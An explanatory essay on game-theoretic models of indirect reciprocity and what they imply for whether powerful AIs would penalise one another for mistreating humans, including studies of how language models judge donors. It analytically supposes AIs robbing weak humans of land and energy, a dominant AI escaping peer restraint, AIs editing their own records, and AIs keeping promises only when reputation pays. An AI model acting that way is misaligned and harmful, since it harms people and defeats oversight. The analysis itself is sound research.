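# Would powerful AIs choose how to judge one another, and would their treatment of humans count?

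## How reputation for treating others works

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties help those who have a good reputation. For example, Alice helps Bob, and Carol, who saw or heard about it, later helps Alice. Bob may never be able to return the favour. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, the same two parties keep meeting and each returns what the other did. Biologists and economists use indirect reciprocity to explain why people help strangers, and much mathematical work has studied which ways of judging one another can keep such help going.

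Suppose that several AIs become much more powerful than people. Each would want to know how the others are likely to treat it, and some of the evidence would be how they have treated humans. Most humans would then be too weak to repay good treatment or punish bad treatment. Whether mistreating them hurt an AI's reputation among its peers would depend on the rule those peers used to judge it. Models of indirect reciprocity are a natural place to look for such rules, although they were developed with large human populations in mind.

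### The donation game

Nearly all of the models use one simple game. Two members of a large population meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient, and only the donor makes a choice. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes.

Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. If everyone helps, each person gains 2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, compared with 0 if everyone refuses. But a donor who will never meet the recipient again is 1 better off refusing, whatever the others do, so everyone refuses when the game is played only once.

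Reputation changes a donor's incentives because observers label her according to what she did, and the label affects whether she gets help when she is the recipient. In the simplest models, the label is either "good" or "bad". In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) follow the usual practice of dividing behaviour into two rules. An assessment rule determines how an observer judges an agent after seeing what it did to someone else. An action rule determines how to treat a partner, given the partner's reputation and sometimes one's own. Researchers call the two rules together a social norm.

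Assessment rules are classified by how much information they use. A first-order rule uses only what the donor did. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, so refusing a bad recipient can count differently from refusing a good one. A third-order rule adds the donor's own earlier reputation. With two labels and two possible acts, a third-order assessment rule must cover eight cases, which makes 256 possible rules. An action rule that depends on both reputations covers four cases, which makes 16 possible rules. That gives 4,096 combinations, and in the mid-2000s the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them.

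### Four ways of judging a donor

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) compare four well-known assessment rules. Each entry below is the donor's resulting reputation.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
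| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Image scoring is the only first-order rule of the four: helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. It is the easiest to grasp, but it has a well-known flaw, which Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. People who follow the norm must refuse to help those with a bad reputation, but doing so damages their own. The other three rules are second-order, meaning that they also take the recipient's reputation into account. Under simple standing, refusing a bad recipient does not make the donor bad. Stern judging requires that refusal, so a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Under shunning, a donor becomes bad by either helping or refusing a bad recipient.

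### A human in the recipient's place

Suppose the donor is a powerful AI, the recipient is a weak human, and the observers are other powerful AIs. If the human has a good label, an AI that refuses to help her gets a bad reputation under all four rules. If she has a bad label, an AI that refuses gets a bad reputation under image scoring and shunning, but a good one under simple standing and stern judging. Stern judging is the worst of the four for her, because an AI that helped her would lose both what it gave her and its good reputation.

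So the human's protection depends on her label, and it is not obvious where she would get one. In the models, everyone takes a turn as donor, and a label records what someone did in that role. A human who has nothing an AI needs never gets that turn, so she has neither helped nor refused anyone, and the table has no column for someone in her position.

Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it could be extended to cover her. But in the models every recipient belongs to the population whose members judge and help one another, so applying the rule to an outsider is a further decision, and the flaw described above makes image scoring a poor candidate anyway. The three second-order rules require a label as an input and produce no verdict without one.

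Some work comes near this gap. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, study a game in which everyone has a reputation but observers may not know the reputations of the people they are watching. Observers could also abstain from judging. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a rule named Staying, under which a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps the reputation she had before. If AIs also applied this rule to recipients without a label, nothing an AI did to a human without one would change its reputation. Abstaining would not count as a defect under the usual tests, at least for bad recipients. Glynatsi and colleagues find that, in the family of norms they study, the one that works like Staying tolerates the widest range of errors.

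*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports an experiment on how people judge conduct toward outsiders. 604 participants in Japan, split into two groups by their taste in paintings, rated donors in 16 scenarios. They gave lower ratings to donors who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation than to donors who refused one with a bad reputation. When they rated donors who had helped, the recipient's reputation mattered more for dealings inside their own group than for dealings inside the other group. This fits the idea that people do not automatically count outsiders as part of the same reputation system, although participants readily used the recipient's reputation for outsiders too. Every recipient had a visible record of five rounds, so the experiment does not show what people do when there is no record.

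### How the models pick a rule

Nobody in these models sits down and chooses how to judge. Selection does the choosing, and researchers represent it in two main ways.

One way to find out which assessment rules would survive is to simulate competition between them. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, set up 64 tribes of 64 people. Everyone in a tribe judged by the same assessment rule, but each person had her own action rule. In each generation, everyone played once with everyone else in the tribe. People then copied the action rules of fellow members, favouring high earners, with an occasional random mutation. Now and then tribes came into conflict. Richer tribes tended to win, and the loser's assessment rule shifted, entry by entry, toward the winner's. The researchers let this run for 9,000 generations before recording which rules had survived, and repeated the whole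 process 500 times for each value of b. Stern judging won, and changing the form of conflict between tribes affected only how quickly it won. The researchers left open how people came to hold their tribe's rule, but suggested that one might think of it as education.

The other way is to test whether a norm resists invasion. Theorists imagine a population in which everyone follows the norm, add a tiny minority of mutants who act differently, and compare earnings. The norm is evolutionarily stable if every possible mutant earns strictly less than the residents. For years theorists could test against every possible mutant only for norms that produce nearly complete cooperation when errors are very rare. Glynatsi and colleagues removed the restrictions on cooperation level and error rate for the case in which everyone agrees on reputations, and their condition for stability is short enough to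 work through by hand.

Take any situation that a donor can face. Let R(C) be the probability that she gets a good label if she helps, and R(D) the probability that she gets one if she refuses. Let Δv be what a good reputation is worth in the long run, compared with a bad one. A norm is stable if and only if

- (R(C) − R(D)) × Δv > c in every situation where its action rule prescribes help, and
- (R(C) − R(D)) × Δv < c in every situation where its action rule prescribes refusal.

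In words, when the norm tells a donor to help, and only then, helping must improve her prospects by more than she gives up. For first- and second-order rules paired with the action rule "help the good, refuse the bad", Δv equals b.

Without errors, R(C) − R(D) is 1 for a good recipient under all four rules, and b exceeds c, so a donor does better by helping, as the norm requires. The rules differ when the recipient is bad. The difference is then −1 under stern judging and 0 under simple standing. Both are below c, so refusing is better and the norm holds. Under image scoring the difference is 1, so a donor does better by helping even though the norm requires refusal, and the norm fails. Shunning passes the test but produces little cooperation, because anyone who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever they do, and even rare mistakes in assessment reduce the share of good reputations to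 one half.

Errors raise the bar. Let μ be the chance that observers assign the wrong label, μₑ the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and ε the chance that a refusal looks like help. Stern judging and simple standing are then stable when

b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)).

With all three at 10 per cent, the recipient has to gain about 1.54 times what the helper gives up. The two rules share one threshold, which is a little surprising given how often stern judging has won in simulations. Which rule does best in this literature depends on how the rules are compared. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging wins because people who deviate from it lose more, which makes invasion harder even though the limits of stability are the same.

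The search by Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight norms, known as the leading eight, that are stable and bring cooperation close to 100 per cent when errors are rare. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) sets out four principles they share. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing her reputation, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. These principles fix five of the eight entries in a third-order assessment rule. The other three, which all concern bad recipients, can each be good or bad, which gives eight norms (2 × 2 × 2). Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among them.

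This kind of selection does not guarantee cooperation. If nobody acts on reputations, a good one has no value (Δv is zero), and no donor has a reason to incur c. Refusing everyone is therefore stable under every assessment rule. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) confirms that under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, a population can settle into either discriminating by reputation or always refusing. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory from pairs to groups and finds 128 norms that can sustain cooperation there, but always refusing remains stable under each of them.

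The second feature is that mutants in the invasion test differ only in how they act, not in how they judge others, because a few deviants cannot change the reputations that a large population assigns. The test can therefore show that a rule's followers would not gain by acting differently once everyone judges by it, but not that any single observer would gain by adopting the rule.

### When observers disagree

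The results so far assume public reputations. Schmid and colleagues compare this to a central authority assigning each label and the whole population adopting it. Under private assessment, each observer forms her own opinion, and small errors spread. Schmid and colleagues simulated a population of 90, split equally among followers of one of the leading eight norms, people who always help and people who always refuse. With a 5 per cent chance of misperceiving an act, followers of the norm came to regard one another as bad 11.6 per cent of the time. The rate exceeded 5 per cent because two observers who disagree about one person then disagree about everyone who deals with that person.

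Stern judging suffers most from this, and the table shows why. If one observer thinks the recipient is good and another thinks he is bad, they will also disagree about the donor under stern judging, whether she helps or refuses. Under simple standing, they will disagree about her only if she refuses, since both will approve if she helps.

Murase and Hilbe (2024) measure agreement as the probability that one observer regards someone as good, given that another does. When everyone watches every interaction but judges privately, with a 2 per cent error rate, this probability is about 0.98 under simple standing and 0.5 under stern judging. With agreement at 0.5, stern judging is not stable at any ratio of benefit to cost (b/c). Simple standing is stable only if b/c is roughly between 1 and 2, which agrees with the range Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had derived by a different method in *Evolutionary stability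 of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023).

They also prove, more generally, that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. She would like to refuse Bob only when Charlie thinks badly of him. If opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so she does best either to help everyone or to help no one. Under stern judging, the reputational benefit of helping is then proportional to 2h − 1, where h is the share of opinions that are good. Stern judging itself pushes h to one half, so the benefit is zero and Alice does better to refuse everyone. Enough gossip can fix this by bringing opinions back into agreement.

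### Cooperation and accuracy

Selection in these models favors assessment rules that keep cooperation going, whether or not the labels they assign predict what people do next, and often the labels don't. In a population where everyone follows stern judging and the usual action rule, a donor's choice depends on the recipient's reputation and not on her own. A member who is labeled bad, perhaps because of a mistake, will therefore act as a donor in her next game just as a good member would. Others use her label to decide how to treat her, but within that population it doesn't help them predict her conduct.

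Labels do carry information when people follow different strategies. In simulations without errors by Schmid and colleagues, followers of the norm ended up rating everyone who always refused to help as bad and everyone else as good. But this sorting is a by-product, and stern judging can get it backwards. Someone who helps everyone will eventually help a bad recipient and be rated bad for it, though no one is more likely to help the observer. An AI that wanted a predictive rule, meaning one chosen only because it best forecasts how another agent will treat the observer, could not simply copy the rules that win these contests.

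### Refusing help and taking things

The donation game leaves out the threat humans would probably have most reason to fear, which is that a much more powerful agent could take what they already have and mostly live on, such as land, food and energy. A donor in the game can only help or do nothing, and a recipient who gets no help ends the round where she began. In one extension of their model, Glynatsi and colleagues let donors lower the recipient's payoff, but only by also lowering their own. That extension models punishment rather than theft, because theft leaves the thief better off.

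Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, build a model around theft. One member of the population gets a chance to steal from another, gaining t while the victim loses d. If they pass up the chance, no one notices and no one's reputation changes. If they steal, they get a bad reputation, but only if the victim had a good one. In a separate game, people can give something up to improve their reputation, for instance by contributing to a shared resource. The model was designed with Yasawa Island in Fiji in mind, where someone may steal crops from villagers who persistently fail to contribute, and the community, which would normally investigate, ignores the theft.

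In Bhui and colleagues' model, people have good reputations if they have enough friends, allies or connections that how others treat them affects those others' reputations. A human without powerful allies therefore doesn't count as good, however she has behaved, and robbing her doesn't hurt the thief's reputation. If she also has nothing to contribute that the powerful value, she can't improve her reputation in the way the model allows. Such a rule would protect humans only if some of the AIs already cared what happened to them.

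In the model, reputation restrains theft most easily when victims lose a great deal and thieves gain little. Stealing food from a hungry neighbour may fit that description. Theft fits it less well when the thief can use what it takes far more productively than the owner could, as a powerful AI might well do with land or energy.

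## What changes when the judges are few and can choose their rule

Selection can favour one rule over another only if many agents use different rules and have time to copy each other. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) shows how much this requires. In its simulation, fifty players meet at random in a million donation games and judge one another privately. The researchers then calculate how much the players using each norm have earned. Players sometimes copy another player's norm, more often when that player earns more, and very rarely adopt a new norm at random.

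This set-up makes five assumptions that may not hold for a handful of superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a handful of superintelligences? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The population is large | No | One judge that changes its rule changes a large share of the opinions that matter to the others |
| Partners meet at random | No: each AI would know the others and could choose whom to deal with | Each can repay or punish a partner directly |
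| There are many rounds | Perhaps: they might deal with each other constantly, but one might also disable another in a single move | If one betrayal can be decisive, a bad reputation comes too late to deter it |
| Successful rules spread by imitation | Not necessarily: each AI could work out in advance what a rule would lead to | A rule need not win a long contest before anyone uses it |
| Everyone takes turns as donor and recipient | Only among the AIs: humans might never have anything the AIs need | Humans never earn a label of their own |

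Imitation has a large effect on which rules succeed. Murase and Hilbe let all third-order norms compete. There are 2,080 of these rather than 4,096, because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a norm doesn't change how anyone behaves. In a single mixed population, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. Cooperative norms appeared, but players who helped everyone did about as well and could spread by chance. Once they were common, players who helped no one took over.

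Simple standing can be stable once everyone follows it, but it can't spread from a few followers among players who always refuse to help. When two refusers meet, the donor refuses a bad recipient, is labelled good for it, and later receives help from the followers. A norm called L1, one of the leading eight, avoids this because a donor who is already bad stays bad after refusing a bad recipient.

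L1 did best when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50. Members played only within their group and mostly copied each other, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Cooperation was then almost complete over a wide range of settings. L1 always treats helping as good, so an AI that judged by it would never think worse of another AI for helping a human, whatever the human's label.

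This is weak evidence about what four AIs would do. L1's success depended on there being many groups, a few of which kept refusing everyone and so stopped indiscriminate helpers from spreading. Four AIs can't form many groups. But AIs that reason about rules in advance could all adopt simple standing at once, so its trouble getting started would no longer matter.

### Three ways to choose a rule

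Suppose AI A has taken land from humans who couldn't stop it, and AI B has to decide how to treat A from now on. Saying that B could choose a rule for judging A can mean three things.

B might only be trying to predict whether an AI that robs humans is more likely to cheat B. In that case it uses a predictive rule, meaning whichever rule answers that question best. The other AIs don't need to agree to this rule or even know about it.

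The AIs might instead agree on a convention, such as refusing to trade with any AI that robs humans. B would then also have to consider whether the others would judge B badly for continuing to trade with A. A convention lasts only if each AI does best by following it when the others do.

Finally, B could publicly commit to stop trading with any AI that robs humans, and arrange to be worse off if it backs out. If A believes this, A may leave the humans alone. But if A robs them anyway, B has to give up trade that it would by then prefer to keep.

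An incentive rule is an assessment rule chosen because applying it changes how agents behave. AIs use one when they adopt a convention or commitment in order to influence others. Such a rule can conflict with a forecast. If B is confident that A will always treat it fairly, B's forecast favours trading with A even when B's incentive rule requires it to refuse.

The rule that is best for each AI individually may also fail as a convention. The flaw in image scoring is a simple example. Donors never do better by helping only people with good images than by treating everyone alike, as Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. Economists have studied the problem in more depth, using models in which players work out their best response rather than copy whoever is doing well.

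### What economists find when players deliberate

Economists call it community enforcement when third parties, rather than the victim, punish a cheat. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. He also showed that cooperation is possible without labels. In the strategy Wolitzky (2022) describes in his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, each player cooperates until someone defects against her, and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the group and eventually hurts the player who started it.

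Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, found another mechanism. Players see only what their partner did in the past and are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to cooperate more often with partners who have better records.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, tested both ideas by adding a few people who don't respond to incentives. Two players from a very large population meet at random and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the other gets −l. So g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector.

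Before choosing, each player sees a small random sample of her partner's past actions toward other people. In the basic version, she doesn't see what those people did to him. She bases her choice on the number of defections in the sample.

Almost everyone picks the strategy that serves them best in the long run, but a tiny share are committed, meaning that they follow a fixed strategy, such as always defecting or tossing a coin, whether or not it benefits them. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) gives some reason to expect such people. In its experiment, information about partners' past play did not necessarily raise cooperation by itself, and some participants were estimated to always defect.

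A few committed players are enough to break the earlier mechanisms. If one person always defects, everyone else should expect that the infection in Kandori's mechanism is already spreading, even if nobody has defected against them for a long time, so they have little reason to keep cooperating. Takahashi's mechanism fails because a partner's past defections become evidence that he is a committed defector. If g and l differ, the gain from defecting depends on how likely he is to defect, so players are no longer indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

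What remains depends on whether g or l is larger. If g is larger, a player gains most by defecting against someone who is about to cooperate. A clean record suggests that a partner will cooperate, which makes him a better target. Heller and Mohlin show that, under mild conditions, everyone except the committed players then always defects. When they allow more complicated strategies, they can show only that full cooperation is impossible.

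If l is larger, cooperation can last, provided that players see at least two past actions. Clark and colleagues' example of such a game is mobbing a predator, which is less dangerous when others join in. Essentially one pattern of behaviour supports full cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model:

- Players cooperate with a partner who has no defections in the sample.
- They defect against a partner who has two or more.
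- When they see exactly one defection, some defect and others forgive.

If everyone forgave a single defection, a player could defect occasionally with almost no risk of punishment, because two defections would rarely appear in the same sample. If everyone punished a single defection, each one would lead to more than one further defection, and cooperation would collapse.

Heller and Mohlin calculate the right balance for a game where g is 1, l is 3 and each player sees two past actions. The committed players decide by coin toss. Suppose Alice sees that Bob defected once. He has a one in three chance of being committed, and so a one in six chance of defecting against her. By defecting, she gains 1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 1, or 4/3. But on average two future partners will see what she did, and she loses 4 for each one who punishes her. If a share q of players punish a single defection, she expects to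 lose 8q. The gain and loss are equal when q is 1/6, so one player in six punishes and the rest forgive.

The donation game is the borderline case. If both players choose at the same time whether to help, helping lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other does, so g equals l. Many strategies can then support cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin find that none is evolutionarily stable when players see only their partners' past actions.

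### When the best forecast undermines the convention

Observers don't necessarily cooperate more when they know more about what happened. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of information, assuming that each player sees at least two past interactions.

| What an observer sees | When full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| What the partner did | g is less than l |
| Whether both sides cooperated | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
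| What both sides did | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
| What the partner did when the other side cooperated, and nothing about what he did when it defected | always |

Players who see a partner's whole record can do worse than players who see only part of it. Suppose g and l are both 3. Defecting against a cooperator gains 3, and each later partner who punishes the defector lowers his payoff by 4. Deterring him therefore takes an average of at least 0.75 punishments per defection. But a player who punishes someone usually does so while that person is cooperating with her, so her own record then shows a defection against a cooperator.

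As a result, most players with that mark on their record are ordinary members who were punishing someone. In a simplified case that Heller and Mohlin work through, ordinary members make up at least three quarters of the players with the mark, and committed players make up the rest. An observer who sees the mark should therefore expect her partner to cooperate if her own record is clean. If she sees that both sides defected, he is more likely to be a committed player who will defect again.

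If she acts on her best forecast, she will therefore be harder on someone who defected against a defector than on someone who defected against a cooperator. But the convention deters people from exploiting cooperators only if she does the reverse. If everyone acts on their best forecast, cooperation breaks down.

Hiding what players did to defectors solves this problem, because players can then defect against likely defectors without damaging their own records. AIs that wanted to cooperate in such a game might therefore have to agree to ignore some evidence, even though each would have a private reason to look at it. However, Heller and Mohlin's population is infinite, and the committed players, whose behaviour is fixed, are a vanishingly small share of it. Among four AIs, one such player would be a quarter of the group.

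To see how simple records can be, Clark and colleagues study a rule that only counts each player's defections. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit, and otherwise both defect. Some cooperation survives if g is less than l/(1 + l), a condition the donation game does not meet. With long lives and few errors, at most l/(1 + l) of the population then cooperates, or about 71 per cent when l is 2.5. In a later paper, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), they find that records usually need some context, and that including how each partner behaved in return is enough.

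These results assume that players can't edit their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) lets players decide whether to disclose evidence of their past actions. With that choice, players in the prisoner's dilemma who expect to live long enough almost always defect. This could be a serious problem for AIs that run indefinitely and control their own logs.

### Why direct dealings matter more in a small group

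If one of four equal AIs refuses to deal with another, or "shuns" it, the shunning AI gives up one of its three partners. Among 1,001 AIs, it would give up only one of 1,000. In a group of N, the share is 1/(N − 1).

This assumes that every partner is worth the same and that a judge can't make up the loss by dealing more with the others. In a large group, a judge could probably find another partner that offers much the same thing. In a group of four, one AI might control computing power or energy that no other AI could replace, and a judge that shunned it would lose more than a third of what it gains from its partners.

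The same fraction also measures how much a victim can harm an offender by refusing to deal with it again. A victim acting alone can take away a third of the offender's partners in a group of four AIs, but only 0.1 per cent in a group of 1,001, so in the larger group it needs third parties to refuse too.

How well this deters cheating depends on how often the same two AIs meet. Suppose that they meet at random and each decides whether to help the other, at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 3 to the other. Refusing saves an AI 1 now, but if its partner refuses from then on, it loses 2 at each later meeting. Let δ be how much an AI values the next round compared with this one. The future meetings are then worth about

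2 × δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(N − 1).

With δ at 0.99, this is 66 among four AIs and about 0.2 among 1,001. The victim's response is easily enough to deter cheating in the small group, but not in the large one. Wolitzky shows more generally that punishment by the victim alone can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ) × N is small. If that product is large, and each player has even a small chance of being a committed defector, cooperation almost disappears unless players have much more information, for example from gossip.

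When victims can punish for themselves, third parties may not add any deterrence. Wolitzky explains this with a 1990 result by Bernheim and Whinston about firms competing in several markets. Suppose there are four AIs, every pair plays the same game, payoffs add up, and each AI sees everything the others do. An AI that expects all three others to punish it for cheating one of them might as well cheat all three. It then gains and loses three times as much as it would if it cheated one AI and only that AI punished it, so the joint threat deters it no better than three separate threats would.

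Each AI also gets its own evidence from direct dealings. If B has traded with A thousands of times, B already knows a lot about how A treats it. Evidence of how A treated others is likely to be more useful before the two have much history together, or when the stakes suddenly become much higher.

Humans are in a different position because they can't punish an AI that mistreats them. Bernheim and Whinston's result therefore doesn't apply, and other AIs could add deterrence that would otherwise be missing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes the threat of exclusion as a powerful way to support cooperation in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. If three AIs shunned a fourth for robbing humans, it would lose all its dealings with its peers. But each of the three would give up a third of its own partners over a wrong done to someone else, and would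 be better off if the other two did the shunning.

### One dominant AI

If there are only two powerful AIs, A and B, then B is the only judge of how A treats humans, and B would lose its only peer by shunning A. If a single AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else, it has no peers to judge it. Humans and weaker AIs could still think badly of it, but they couldn't penalize it for a bad reputation. How it treated them would depend on its goals and on any limits its developers had managed to build in. Its record might still matter to it if it expected to meet an equal later, but only if that equal could find out what it had done and would care.

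## Whether AI systems inherit human rules of judgement

AIs able to choose how to judge one another might already have rules for doing so. If they learned from human writing, they might praise and blame much as people do. This could give humans some protection even if no AI had calculated that protecting them was worthwhile.

### Honour as an evolutionary shortcut

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that a very capable AI would share human rules of judgement. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the human sense of honour depends on the particular way people evolved.

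People often keep a promise even after the other side has done its part and has nothing more to offer. The usual explanation is that a reputation for honesty attracts future partners. But this benefit comes much later, and a general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to be honest only when one's reputation is at stake.

Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system, each meant to improve its output slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would arrive at the same shortcut, because a capable AI could work out when a good reputation was worth having and keep its promises only then. They compare this to curiosity, saying that an AI may investigate surprising things because that is useful, without enjoying murder mysteries.

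Their argument about keeping promises extends to judging others. A woman who sees a man cheat a beggar may think badly of him without asking whether he would cheat her. If that reaction evolved because it helped people avoid bad partners, it is a shortcut too. An AI that wanted to know how another AI would treat it could try to estimate that directly, and would not need to disapprove of anything.

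Human honour is also least reliable towards strangers and the weak, and humans would be both to a powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers, and that European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, though they acknowledge that other rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. An AI that inherited human rules might therefore also inherit the exceptions people make when the other party is weak or foreign.

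### What language models learn from people

Evolution had to produce a sense of honour through genes, but a language model learns from text that is already full of praise and blame. Gradient descent can reproduce those judgements just by making the model better at predicting what people write, without finding evolution's shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people.

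In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) measured which rules language models apply when judging people. They gave 21 models the same 43,200 prompts, each describing a person who either helped someone or refused to. Each prompt told the model whether it had previously thought the other person good or bad, and asked it to call the first person "good" or "bad". The prompts combined five phrasings, 16 names from four regions of the world, and a range of situations, such as a request for money to buy food. The models date from 2023 to February 2025.

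The table shows how often six of the models called the donor good.

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
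| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

The models nearly agreed on how to judge donors who met good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 approved of almost every donor who helped, and all but Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest, disapproved of at least three-quarters of those who refused. The models disagreed much more about bad recipients, particularly about whether a donor who refused to help one was still good. In most model families, newer and larger versions more often judged such donors good, which moved them from image scoring toward simple standing.

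If powerful AIs judged one another in these ways, an AI would seldom damage its reputation by helping a human. Fifteen of the models approved more than 95 per cent of the time of helping a recipient with a bad reputation, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which penalises such help. A human without a label might also benefit from the models that lean toward image scoring, but the move toward simple standing would make a human's label matter more.

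The models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt described a specific need and stated what the helper would give up and what the help would achieve. The four standard rules cannot account for this difference because they ignore both the recipient's need and what the helper would give up. Changing the names to suggest a different gender or region shifted the results by up to almost 10 per cent. Each percentage in the table is therefore an average of judgements that varied with these details.

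It is harder to say whether the models inherited these rules from people, because Pires and colleagues didn't give human participants the same prompts. The Japanese participants in Tateishi and Imada's experiment did judge refusals of good recipients more harshly than refusals of bad ones, as most of the models did. But if the models had all absorbed one rule from human writing, they should have agreed about bad recipients as well. Even two models from the same developer differed widely. Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of refusing a bad recipient 14 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62 per cent. Some of that gap may come from missing answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge on so little information, especially when the donor had refused to help, and the averages leave those cases out.

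### Would these rules sustain cooperation?

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people who all adopted one model's judgements. Each person could always help, never help, or help only those with good reputations, and tended to copy people with higher payoffs. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5, and both error rates were 1 per cent. The cooperation index is the long-run probability that a donor helps.

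| Rule | Index with public reputations | Cooperation with private reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | about 0.96 | almost none |
| Simple standing | about 0.75 | almost none |
| Image scoring | about 0.51 | moderate |
| Shunning | about 0.24 | almost none |

Stern judging and simple standing are stable under the same conditions in Glynatsi and colleagues' analysis, so stability doesn't explain the gap between them here. A likely explanation is the weakness that Murase and Hilbe found, in which people who help everyone spread by chance and people who never help then take over. People who help everyone keep a good reputation under simple standing, but under stern judging they lose it when they help bad recipients. Image scoring fails the stability test, but its index can still be well above zero because the index is an average over a population whose behaviour keeps changing.

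Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same opinions, but almost none when opinions were private and each person formed her own. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements produced moderate cooperation in both cases. Observers who use image scoring can disagree about the recipient and still agree about the donor, because the rule ignores the recipient's reputation. A few AIs deciding which rule to share would therefore first need to know how often their opinions of one another would differ.

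### Giving a model a goal

In another part of the study, Pires and colleagues came closer to asking a model to choose a rule for a purpose. They told four of the models that their opinion of the donor could affect whether others helped in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This is an instruction to use an incentive rule. The table shows how often the models approved of each act toward a bad recipient, before and after the instruction.

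| Model | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% → 87% | 70% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 83% | 1% → 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% → 100% | 53% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 100% | 21% → 15% |

All four models moved toward image scoring, two of them only slightly. In the researchers' own simulation, image scoring produces much less cooperation than stern judging or simple standing when reputations are public. So three models moved away from the better rules. Llama 3.1 8B may have improved, because it had started between image scoring and shunning.

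The models may not have worked out what each rule would lead to. When told to promote cooperation, they praised people who cooperated and blamed those who didn't, which was the obvious choice but a mistake in this setting. They may have fallen back on a familiar human habit even when they had a reason to choose something else. However, the prompt didn't say whether reputations were public or private, and if they were private, image scoring was the best of the four rules. The models also had to judge one donor at a time, so they never had the chance to compare whole rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with the same goal and time to simulate the consequences.

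The closest test on newer models, in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, used a different game, in which three players each decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is split equally among them. Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge a player in every combination of act and reputations, 50 times each. With no further guidance, both models mostly approved of paying in and disapproved of refusing, whatever the players' reputations, much as image scoring would. The prompts labelled the acts neutrally as "X" and "Y", but described paying in as voluntarily taking on a burden for a shared benefit, which may have encouraged approval.

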